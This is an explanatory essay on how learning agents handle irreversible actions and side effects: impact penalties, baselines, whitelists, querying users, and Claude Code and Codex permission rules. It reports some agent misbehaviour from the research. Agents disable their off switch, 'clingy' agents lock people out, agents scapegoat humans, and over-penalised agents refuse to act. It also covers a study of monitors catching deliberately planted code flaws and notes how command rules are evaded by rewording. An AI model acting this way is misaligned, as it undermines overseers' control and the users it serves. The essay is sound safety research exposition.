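A designer could instead apply the ban while the agent is learning and lift it for deployment. The agent's judgement is worst during training, and it makes many attempts, so even a small chance of damage on each one adds up. Refusal also matters less at that stage because nobody is relying on the agent to finish the task. Researchers already treat the two stages differently. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the EARL benchmark for robots that practise with little human help, evaluates an agent's continuing performance separately from its performance in deployment.

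An agent trained under a complete ban on irreversible actions has no practice at taking them. A cooking robot that has never broken an egg, for example, does not know how hard to tap the shell, what to do with the raw egg afterwards, or which ways of breaking eggs go wrong. If the ban is lifted, the robot has to learn this in a customer's kitchen without the protection the ban gave, so the original argument for refusing applies again.

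Robots often do badly in situations their training didn't cover. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trained a low-cost arm to place a cube in a tray, always starting from the same pose. The arm succeeded on its own but failed five times out of five when each attempt began wherever the last had ended. Returning it to the familiar pose between attempts fixed the problem. After an irreversible step, a robot may have no familiar state to return to.

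In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much practice can help. They trained real robots on eight tasks, including pouring and box folding. In box folding, small errors can build up into folds that the robot cannot correct. The better of two policies that had only imitated human demonstrations succeeded 48% of the time on each of these two tasks. After practice, the robots succeeded in every test trial on all eight tasks. Practice improved every part of each task, so the gap does not show how much it helped with the steps that are hard to undo. Still, a 48% success rate would be a poor basis for a first attempt on something irreplaceable.

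The agent could practise on something expendable. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies in a simulator, which can be reset freely, and transfers them to real robots without further training. It reports "non-trivial success rates" on complex tasks that involve a lot of contact, which is encouraging but well short of what surgery would require. A cook could practise on spare eggs. Both options keep a stricter rule during learning, but they give up the complete ban because the agent performs the irreversible step in training. The rule now forbids that step only on things that matter, and somebody has to specify what those are.

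### What recent robot benchmarks include

Recent work on reset-free learning, in which robots practise with little or no human help resetting the scene between attempts, mostly does not test this problem. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) observes that earlier methods commonly rely on learned undo behaviours, on tasks that set each other up, or on planned sequences of practice. The first two require tasks whose results can be reversed, which excludes tasks like making an omelette.

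*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 16 tasks, each of which involves putting an object on a receptacle. None requires an irreversible step, though objects do accidentally fall off the table or roll out of reach. OpenVLA, a pretrained robot model, had a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset after every task and 0% when it was reset after every 32 tasks.

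Wu and colleagues also tried a learned reset modelled on *Leave no Trace* with a second model, SpatialVLA. The learned reset did no better than resetting at fixed intervals, while a scripted check that reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. This is evidence against relying on learned resets, though perhaps not against early aborts, because the robot could still enter unrecoverable states while it was learning to reset.

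Telrandhe and Sharma chose two tasks for their real arm, placing the cube in the tray and taking it out, because each undoes the other. Again, neither task required permanent damage. Over 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded on 79% of attempts under one scheduling rule and 66% under another.

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents improve the policies of real robots. One task requires an irreversible action, because the robot must pick up scissors and cut the tail off a zip tie. The system reached a 99% success rate on a group of tasks that included this one, with eight retries allowed. It restores the scene automatically between trials, often to just before the hardest part of the task, so it is not a reset-free benchmark. But it cannot rejoin the cut plastic, and every further cut needs uncut material. A ban on irreversible actions during learning would have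 kept the robot from practising the cut.

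## The case for weighing the damage against the task

A robot that cuts the tail off a zip tie destroys a few centimetres of plastic. If it also cuts the cable beside the tie, it destroys something more useful, which the task didn't require. People who favour weighing the damage want to penalise the agent for each cut in proportion to what it destroys. The agent then cuts the tie, because finishing the task is worth more than the plastic, and leaves the cable alone, because cutting it would add to the penalty and bring no reward. An all-or-nothing penalty can't produce this behaviour, as the Box experiment showed.

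### Three ways to measure damage

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. For each x, the formula compares how reachable x would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now. Gains count as zero, so they cannot cancel losses elsewhere. If the agent could have reached every state from the baseline, and can now reach each state either with certainty or not at all, d is the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach.

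Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured damage by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing how much of them it could collect if it tried. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) − β · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

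where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to collect of auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The division expresses the change as a share of what the agent could attain by waiting. (Turner and colleagues write the weight as λ.)

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Five randomly generated ones were enough to keep the box out of the corner on a board with the Box layout. Turner and colleagues explain that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For example, spilled paint hampers every goal that involves a clean factory floor.

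The formula also penalizes gains, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that compared the agent's effects with never having acted, agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses, but not when they were penalized for any change. But penalizing gains also discourages useful work, such as sharpening a knife, which lets a robot do more than before. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) returns to penalizing only negative effects.

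*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want another task done in the same place afterwards. It adds a bonus to the task reward:

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i. Vᵢ(s) is close to 1 if the agent could finish task i quickly from state s, and 0 if it could not finish it. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and a small fraction before then, which spreads part of the bonus over the episode. In the experiments, each future task was to reach one particular state, and all of these tasks were equally likely. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for every future task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

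A plain reversibility bonus is the special case in which the only possible future task is to restore the starting state, so an agent that breaks one egg loses the whole bonus.

### When careful work scores highest

A penalty that grows with the damage solves the problem of the vase between the counter and the stove in the kitchen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking the eggs puts 10% of states out of reach and breaking both the eggs and the vase puts 30% out of reach. The agent receives a single penalty of β times that share.

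| What the agent does | Score | β = 5 | β = 100 | β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks and spares the vase | 48 − 0.1β | 47.5 | 38 | −2 |
| Cooks and breaks the vase | 50 − 0.3β | 48.5 | 20 | −100 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Careful cooking scores highest for any β between 10 and 480. With the all-or-nothing penalty, no β achieved this.

The same sums work for any task. Let R be the task reward (a plain number here, unlike the reachability R(x; y)), c the cost of taking care, n the necessary damage and Δ the avoidable damage. Careful work scores R − c − βn, careless work scores R − β(n + Δ), and doing nothing scores 0. Careful work beats careless work if β is above c/Δ, and it beats doing nothing if β is below (R − c)/n. A working β therefore exists only if

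c/Δ < (R − c)/n

The ratio of avoidable to necessary damage must be larger than the ratio of the reward lost by taking care to the reward that remains. In the kitchen, the avoidable damage is twice the necessary damage, and the reward lost is about 4% of what remains, so this condition is easily met.

No value of β works for a demolition. Suppose the reward is still 50 and taking care still lowers the score by 2, but knocking down the house removes 90% of reachable states and knocking down the neighbour's fence removes another 1%. Sparing the fence improves the agent's score only if β is above 200, but careful demolition scores less than zero once β passes about 53. The agent therefore flattens both the house and the fence at low weights and neither at high weights. For any β to work, the reward would have to be above 182 or the fence would have to account for more than 3.75% of states.

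Relative reachability can produce this situation even in a kitchen because of how it counts states. In a room where every object is either whole or broken, a given egg is whole in half of all possible arrangements, so breaking it puts half the states out of reach. Breaking the second egg removes another quarter, and breaking the third removes another eighth. After a three-egg omelette, breaking the vase removes only another 6.25% of states, and β has to lie between 32 and about 55. With a fourth egg, no β works. By the same count, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

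Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. With suitable weights, or an auxiliary reward for each object, the penalty would be the same for each broken vase. But the designer would then have to list objects, which these measures were meant to avoid, and only people could say what each object is worth.

Another option is to drop the weight altogether. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of task performance, called the slack. In the demolition, a slack of 2 points would save the fence, because the agent no longer weighs the necessary damage against the reward. But the agent would also knock down the house for a job worth almost nothing. The paper instead proposes the reverse order, in which the agent first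 rules out actions that cause unacceptable harm to others and then pursues its own objective among those that remain. It also notes that the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, which may differ from what other people stand to lose.

### Choosing the baseline

How much damage the agent is penalized for also depends on the baseline. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalized for lost states relative to the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

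If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the meal no longer counts against the agent, but the agent may undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

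Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, as in the sums for the kitchen. This works less well when a necessary step causes damage later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty.

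For this reason, the paper runs its baseline from the start of the episode. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, it suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it off.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would not count as damage. A surgical robot halfway through an operation would have the same problem.

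### The future-task experiment

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* compared the future-task bonus with a plain reversibility bonus on several small boards. On the Vase and Box boards, the agent earned a point for reaching the goal. Soko-coin-2 has two boxes and two coins, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. On both, the agent earned a point for each coin it collected, and boxes stood in the way. Collecting a coin removes it permanently, so the task requires irreversible actions. Pushing a box into a position it can't leave may be quicker than going around it, but the task doesn't require that.

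The table shows the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

| Bonus | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus worked in Vase, but on the other boards it did no better than having no safeguard. In Soko-coin, the agent lost the bonus by collecting coins and then had no reason to treat the boxes carefully. The future-task agent also lost part of its bonus with each coin, but it could keep the part that depended on being able to move the boxes later, so it went around the boxes.

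The exact method computes the value of future tasks separately for each state, which takes too much memory on the largest board. The neural network estimates these values instead. Using these estimates prevented 88% of side effects in Vase, 78% in Box, about 73% in Soko-coin-2 and 65% in Soko-coin-3. The approximation is useful, but it worked less well as the boards became more complicated, which is discouraging for environments as large as a real kitchen.

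The same agents also played Sushi. The exact future-task agent interfered with the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. The neural version averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

### How the researchers chose β

The researchers trained agents at eight values of β, from 0.3 to 1,000, and kept the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward. For the neural version, they accepted 90% of the full reward, so some of that agent's caution may have lowered its task reward.

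This is a fairer test than Krakovna and colleagues' earlier one, which chose β using a performance score hidden from the agent. Without knowing which side effects to look for, a designer can still see whether the agent finishes the task. In the invented kitchen example, the rule would select a β near 480, and the agent would spare the vase even if the designer had not thought of the vase.

But a designer who follows the rule can't tell from it when no β works. At a β of 50, the demolition agent finishes the job but also flattens the fence. The designer would see that the job was completed and keep β near 50.

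The rule also depends on the agent being able to attempt the task many times. In these experiments, training took at least 50,000 episodes for each setting, and up to a million for the exact method on Soko-coin, but a demolition crew gets only one attempt at each house. The agent could practice in a simulator, but the best β there may not suit the real job. If a new task gives the same reward as the omelette but requires twice the damage, the upper limit on β falls from 480 to 240, and an agent tuned to 480 refuses the task. Choosing the highest β that works therefore leaves no margin for a task that is slightly more destructive than expected.

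Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent acts effectively. If waiting is safe, this is a better approach to a new task, because the agent begins by doing too little. In the kitchen, lowering β from 1,000 would produce careful cooking first. An agent that can plan ahead could show a person its plan at each weight before acting, but one that learns only by trial and error would need retraining whenever the weight changed.

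In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never reached the goal when the penalty weight β was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer collect any auxiliary reward and received the full penalty. Its net reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − β. This matches the general condition with a reward of 1, necessary damage of 1 and nothing lost by taking care.

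### A soft penalty in Sokoban

*There Is No Turning Back* tested its penalty method on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Pushing a box against a wall is often irreversible and usually makes the level impossible to finish, but it is necessary when a marked square is beside the wall. A rule that blocked every such push would make those levels unsolvable.

The penalty still allows these pushes. The agent loses points for a step that the chronological model rates as very unlikely to happen in reverse, but it gains 1 point for each box on a marked square and 10 for finishing the level. On 1,000 levels with four boxes each, the penalty clearly improved the agent's performance, and the agent learned to solve all the levels consistently. The researchers attribute this to better exploration, because an agent that pushes boxes at random early in training soon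 gets stuck and wastes the rest of the attempt.

This is good evidence that a soft penalty can discourage irreversible steps without preventing the necessary ones. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because the experiment measured how many levels the agent solved, and every box was part of the task, so the agent had nothing unrelated to damage. The penalty also depends on the model's confidence that a step cannot be undone, not on how much the step destroys.

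The same method kept an agent on the stone path in Turf, the lawn gridworld. The penalty there was at most 0.1 per step, and reaching the goal earned 1 point. If the only route had led across the grass, the agent could have spoiled several squares and still gained more than it lost.

### Larger tests in SafeLife

The boards in most of these experiments have few enough states for a computer to list. SafeLife is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Disturbing one pattern can set off changes that spread across the board. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, said that attainable utility preservation needed further research before it could work in large, changing environments.

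A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method there in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). In three of their four tasks, the agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas. In the fourth, prune-still-easy, it earned points for removing red cells. The boards also contained green patterns, which did not affect the task reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

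The agent had a single auxiliary reward, generated by a neural network that compressed each view of the board into one number. The network was trained on views collected by moving at random, with nothing to indicate that green cells mattered. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
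|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. This is encouraging, because *SafeLife 1.0* had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster.

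They also tried penalizing every difference from the starting board. On the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, that penalty matched or beat attainable utility preservation on side effects but earned less reward. On append-spawn, where new cells appear at random, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing. Turner and colleagues point out that the simpler penalty applies to moving a crate even if the agent could easily move it back.

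The penalty's weight mattered here too. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learned the task before the penalty became important. They warn that if the weight is too large, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent was more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

These results are weaker evidence about necessary damage than about side effects in general, since the agent can destroy the grey cells it creates. The penalty helped least on prune-still-easy, the task most like a demolition because it consists of removing things, but one task isn't enough to show why. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same boards used for training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more boards.

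### Adjusting the weight during the work

More recent work still subtracts damage from benefit but changes how designers measure the damage or set its weight. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its outcome minus β times its harm rate compared with a reference action. In one of its examples, complications from surgery may leave early-stage patients with a worse quality of life than a less invasive treatment would. The same irreversible operation could therefore be worthwhile for some patients and not others.

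Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. The designer chooses a target rate of harm, α. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new β = old β + η · (loss − α)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious, and a run of harmless ones makes it less so. Over a long enough period, the average loss settles at or below α.

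In one test, an agent crossed a grid inhabited by animals that were common in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the winter agent stood still for up to 33 of its 70 steps and visited 19 squares. With an adjustable weight, it stood still for at most 12 steps and visited 36 squares, but did more harm (55 compared with 19). In summer, the agent did less harm with the adjustable weight than with the fixed one (61 compared with 88). These figures come from one example run in each season, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it precisely.

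Overman and Bayati also tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Weaker models reviewed the solutions, and the system penalized those whose reviews differed most from the reviews of the shortest attempt. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a planted flaw and 29% solved the problem. With a penalty set to limit flaws to 5%, the rate fell to 5.0%, but only 14.3% of the chosen solutions solved the problem. Always choosing the shortest attempt solved 12.0%, so at that setting the method gave up most of the benefit of the stronger solutions.

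An adjustable weight removes the need to find the right β in advance, but it adjusts in response to harm that has already happened. A surgical robot that injures one patient's bile duct may be more careful with the next, but the first patient is still injured. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also requires a harmless fallback action and some way to observe the losses.

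In another experiment, on text adventure games, Overman and Bayati counted only the ethical violations beyond the minimum that any available action would cause, so the agent was not penalized for harm it could not avoid. For the demolition, this would make n zero, and the agent would spare the fence at any β above 200. But the minimum is taken over every action available at that moment, including those that abandon the task. A cook can always put the egg down, so breaking it would still count as avoidable unless the designer compared it only with actions that lead to a finished omelette.

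## The case for exempting what the task needs

No penalty weight worked for the demolition because the penalty covered the house as well as the fence. A designer could instead keep the rule against irreversible actions and list the changes the job requires as exceptions. With the house exempt, raising β can't stop the demolition, so the designer can raise it until the agent spares the fence. Similarly, if breaking eggs is exempt, the cook spares the vase at any β above 2, however many eggs the recipe takes. The designer could even ban every irreversible change that isn't on the list.

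Mistakes in a list of permissions also tend to be less harmful than mistakes in a list of prohibitions. If the designer forgets to permit something, the agent leaves a job unfinished and somebody can add the missing entry, whereas a forgotten prohibition may let the agent break something.

### Whitelisting

A year before *Conservative Agency*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), proposed a penalty with exceptions of this kind. The agent divides what it sees into objects. For each object, it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to, such as vase, egg or chair. The penalty is proportional to how much probability the agent's actions move between classes, but changes on the agent's whitelist are exempt.

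Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent bumps a table. Its belief that an object is a vase falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and its belief that the object is a pile of shards rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The bump moved 0.8 of the probability, so the penalty is 0.8 times the weight the designer chose. An equal shift from "egg" to "broken egg" incurs no penalty if that change is on the list.

The designer can show the agent a few videos of acceptable behaviour instead of writing the entries by hand. The agent may then make any change of class that occurs in the videos. Each entry works in one direction only, so permission to turn dirty plates into clean ones doesn't allow the reverse. Entries also combine. If eggs may become broken eggs and broken eggs may become omelettes, then eggs may become omelettes.

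A list of classes is rigid, since permission to break hens' eggs doesn't cover ducks' eggs. Turner therefore sketched a second version, in which the agent represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects should lie close together. The penalty for changing an object from z₁ to z₂ depends on the distance to the nearest permitted change:

D(z₁, z₂) = min [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)]

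Here d is straight-line distance, and the minimum is taken over the permitted changes, each of which leads from a z_start to a z_end. The penalty would be small for breaking a duck's egg and much larger for breaking a vase.

Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent and a whitelisting agent both earned a task reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no penalty in that reward for breaking objects. Turner also made the agents' object recognition unreliable, with an average confidence of 80% in the right class and varying amounts of noise. The ordinary agent reached every goal but broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost nothing. It reached every goal at moderate noise but failed in up to 10 of the 100 gridworlds as the noise increased.

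This is reasonable evidence that penalizing unlisted changes protects objects on small boards, but much weaker evidence that a list lets an agent do destructive work well, because the agent's task was only to reach a square.

The penalty also misses damage that leaves an object in the same class. Turner's example is passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which the agent could do without penalty because the object would still be classed as a hard drive. This is a serious gap for an agent that works with data.

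### Changes that other people make

The main objection to whitelisting is that it penalizes the agent for damage no matter who causes it, so the agent loses points when a person drops a plate. It could avoid the loss by locking the plates away or keeping people out of the kitchen. Turner raised this problem in the original post and called such an agent "clingy". Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on the post, considered it the most damning flaw, because a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved agent behave badly.

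Demski also saw a problem with timing. If an agent is penalized only for immediate effects, it would not care about vases that fall over after it has finished. If it is penalized for later effects, it might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would go on to cause many changes that aren't on the list.

Turner's post already included a partial remedy, a quota for each kind of change. The penalty would apply only to changes beyond the number that would have happened had the agent done nothing, so a plate that somebody was going to drop anyway would add no penalty. But the agent would still be penalized for how people react to it. If the agent moves a vase and the owner then decides to smash it, the broken vase counts against the agent, because the owner would have left the vase alone had the agent done nothing.

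Two weeks later, Turner proposed a fuller answer in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018). At each step, the agent works out which effects would occur only if it took that step, allowing for how people respond to what they see it do. It is penalized once for each of those effects and not at all for what people choose to do. But the agent can now avoid the penalty by getting a person to do the damage, which Turner later called scapegoating. Turner suspected that clinginess and scapegoating trade off against each other, because no simple rule separates forcing someone to break a vase from doing something after which they happen to break one.

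How much clinginess matters depends on the agent's power and on who is nearby. Turner thought that when the agent is alone, whitelisting came close to what people want. Clinginess would be a minor problem in a robot arm bolted to a counter, but an agent that runs a company's servers could lock its colleagues out of them.

### Asking which features are locked

An agent can also find out what belongs on the list by asking the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the agent's surroundings as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features (free) and must never change others (locked). It doesn't know about the rest, and treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

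Asking the user about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent first rules out those it would have no reason to change. It finds the best plan assuming it may change any unknown feature. It then locks features that this plan changes, finds the best remaining plan, and repeats until the plans change no new features.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes require moving either box 1 or box 2 and then opening an inner door. A fourth route goes around the boxes and through the same door. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or an outside door, because none of the best plans would change them.

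The agent chooses which of the remaining features to ask about by comparing how badly each possible set of questions could turn out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the carpet route takes 6 steps, the routes that move box 1 and box 2 take 8 and 9, the route around the boxes takes 12, and a long detour that changes nothing takes 20. The agent may ask only once, about two features. For each pair, it finds the case in which asking about a different pair would have saved the most steps. This saving is the pair's maximum regret.

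| Features asked about | Worst case | Steps taken | Steps with better questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and box 1 are free | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Only the door and box 1 are free | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Door and box 1 | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The other three pairs have regrets of 12 or 14, so the agent asks about the carpet and the door. Asking about a box but not the door would achieve nothing, because moving the box helps only if the robot may also open the door.

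Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot wasn't told whether it was allowed to dirty any of them. The method always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it was much faster than the search when the robot could ask about more carpets. It outperformed a greedy method, which picks questions one at a time, mainly when there were many relevant carpets and few questions. The advantage was largest with ten relevant carpets and four questions. All the methods chose good questions when the robot could ask about nearly everything.

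The trials didn't involve real people, who may misunderstand a question or answer carelessly. Zhang and colleagues also kept the left column and top row free of carpets, so the robot always had a safe route and its questions could only save time. A cook making an omelette has no such route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case by having the agent ask about as few features as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. A cook that didn't know whether it could break the eggs would therefore ask about them instead of doing nothing.

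In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, a reader asked Turner how whitelisting compared with the 2018 method. Turner replied that real rooms don't come divided into features, so an agent has to decide whether a door that is ajar counts as open. Turner also objected that an agent using the 2018 method would do anything to avoid an unknown effect, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a whitelisting penalty. But some designers would prefer the stricter 2018 method for damage that can't be undone.

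### Effects that follow from the goal

Two years before either proposal, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) suggested an exemption that needs no list. In its example, an agent has to build a house while having as little impact as possible. The owner will live in the house for years, which may affect the owner's career and the local economy. A penalty on all effects would include these, so the agent might build the house and then keep the owner out.

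They propose exempting whatever is causally downstream of achieving the goal. Roughly, an effect is downstream if it would not have happened had the agent failed to achieve the goal but done everything else the same. The owner couldn't live in the house if it weren't finished, so the owner's later life is exempt. The same exemption would remove the agent's reason to kill Demski's cured patient, because whatever the patient does later follows from the cure.

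If the goal is a cooked omelette on a plate, someone eating it is downstream of the goal, and so is the dirty plate they leave. Breaking the eggs is upstream because it is a means to the goal, and the eggs would still be broken if the omelette burned at the last moment. The exemption therefore doesn't cover breaking them. The vase would also still be broken, so the exemption treats the eggs and the vase alike.

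Exempting means as well as results would go too far. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an agent that tears down nearby houses for building materials, which they consider an unacceptable side effect. Those materials would be a means to the new house, just as the eggs are a means to the omelette. Taylor and colleagues note that the agent would have to ask its operator about tolerable effects that don't follow from the goal, such as spending money on materials.

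A reader raised the same difficulty in the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, asking how an agent could limit its side effects if its task was to make money. Taylor hoped the agent could list the effects of its plan, such as other people having less money, and score them. The reader doubted that any score could separate selling useful gadgets from hacking a bank unless it captured most of what the user cares about.

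The downstream exemption is therefore a useful addition to a whitelist but a poor replacement for one. It covers the results of the job, which would be tedious to list, but the designer still has to list the damage done along the way.

### How many eggs, and whose

A whitelist entry that permits breaking eggs applies to every egg the agent can reach. If tipping a full carton into the bowl is quicker than picking out three eggs, an agent that loses a point for each step will tip in the carton. It could also use a neighbour's eggs. The entry still permits the agent to break eggs after the omelette is finished, when its next job is to tidy the fridge.

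Turner's quota doesn't solve this, because it is set to the number of eggs that would have broken if the agent had done nothing, which is normally zero. A quota of three would work, but someone would have to set it for each recipe.

A designer could define Zhang and colleagues' features more precisely, giving each egg its own feature and freeing only three of them, or allowing the number of eggs in the carton to fall from twelve to nine. Zhang and colleagues mention similar limits, such as allowing the robot to move a box only a short distance. They also describe "revertible" features, such as a door that the agent may open if it closes it again by the end. But more detailed permissions require the agent to compute more plans, in the worst case as many as there are possible states.

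The contexts in which an action is allowed are harder to specify than the amount allowed. One commenter on Turner's post considered an agent with permission to paint tiles. The videos the agent sees are unlikely to show every pair of colours, so it has to generalize from the pairs they do show. If it generalizes in the same way about traffic lights, it will treat permission to change a red light to green as permission to change a green light to red. Turner agreed that this example made it hard to expect reasonable generalization, but wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

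A commenter on the follow-up post gave a similar example of an agent putting a vase on a conveyor belt. In one building the belt will smash the vase, while in a vase factory it carries the vase to the next stage of production. Whether the whitelist should let "vase near belt" become "vase on belt" depends on what the belt does, so the whitelist has to include knowledge of the particular task, which brings back much of the work it was supposed to save.

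### Allow and deny rules in coding agents

Coding agents already use lists of permitted and forbidden actions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of rule for commands the agent runs on a user's computer. An allow rule lets a command run without approval, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule holds it until the user approves it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

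This order makes it hard to ban something and then exempt what the task needs. A user who denies every command beginning with `rm`, which deletes files, cannot then allow the one deletion the task needs. The user has to remove the ban, allow that deletion, and rely on approval prompts for the others. Rules about files can include exceptions. A user can block the agent from reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, where programs often keep passwords, except for one named `sample.env`.

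Command rules match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't stop the same upload written as `git -C . push`. Anthropic describes rules that try to restrict a command's arguments as "fragile". For firmer limits, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites a command can reach no matter how the agent writes it.

Claude Code does deal with one version of the egg problem. The `find` command searches for files but can also delete them, and a general permission to use `find` doesn't cover deletion. The user can allow one exact deletion command, such as one that clears the files from a build folder. If the command contains a wildcard, which lets it match many files at once, Claude Code asks every time.

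Permission rules are coarser for agents that operate a browser or other connected software. In Claude Code, a user can allow particular websites for the built-in tool that fetches pages, but an allow rule for a connected browser tool covers every use of that tool. A user who allows a button-clicking tool so that the agent can click "Next" also allows it to click "Delete".

OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a similar system, which it labels experimental. When the agent tries to run a command outside its sandbox, each rule that matches the command's first words can allow it, prompt the user or forbid it, and the strictest matching rule applies. Codex splits simple chains of commands before checking them, so permission to run `git add` doesn't extend to a deletion joined onto the end. A user can also attach examples of commands that a rule should and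 shouldn't match. Codex checks these when it loads the rule, which would catch some mistakes before they affect a command.

Many users write allow rules that exempt far more than any one task needs, probably because a broad rule stops the requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. These last two figures may be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything, or shares of the rule-writers, in which case about half did.

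Other developers declare no permissions at all. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents, about 0.5%, a figure it treats as indicative. By comparison, 33% of 24,436 files for automated software builds declared them. Developers also write restrictions as ordinary instructions to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files, and examines whether Claude Code has a built-in control for such rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

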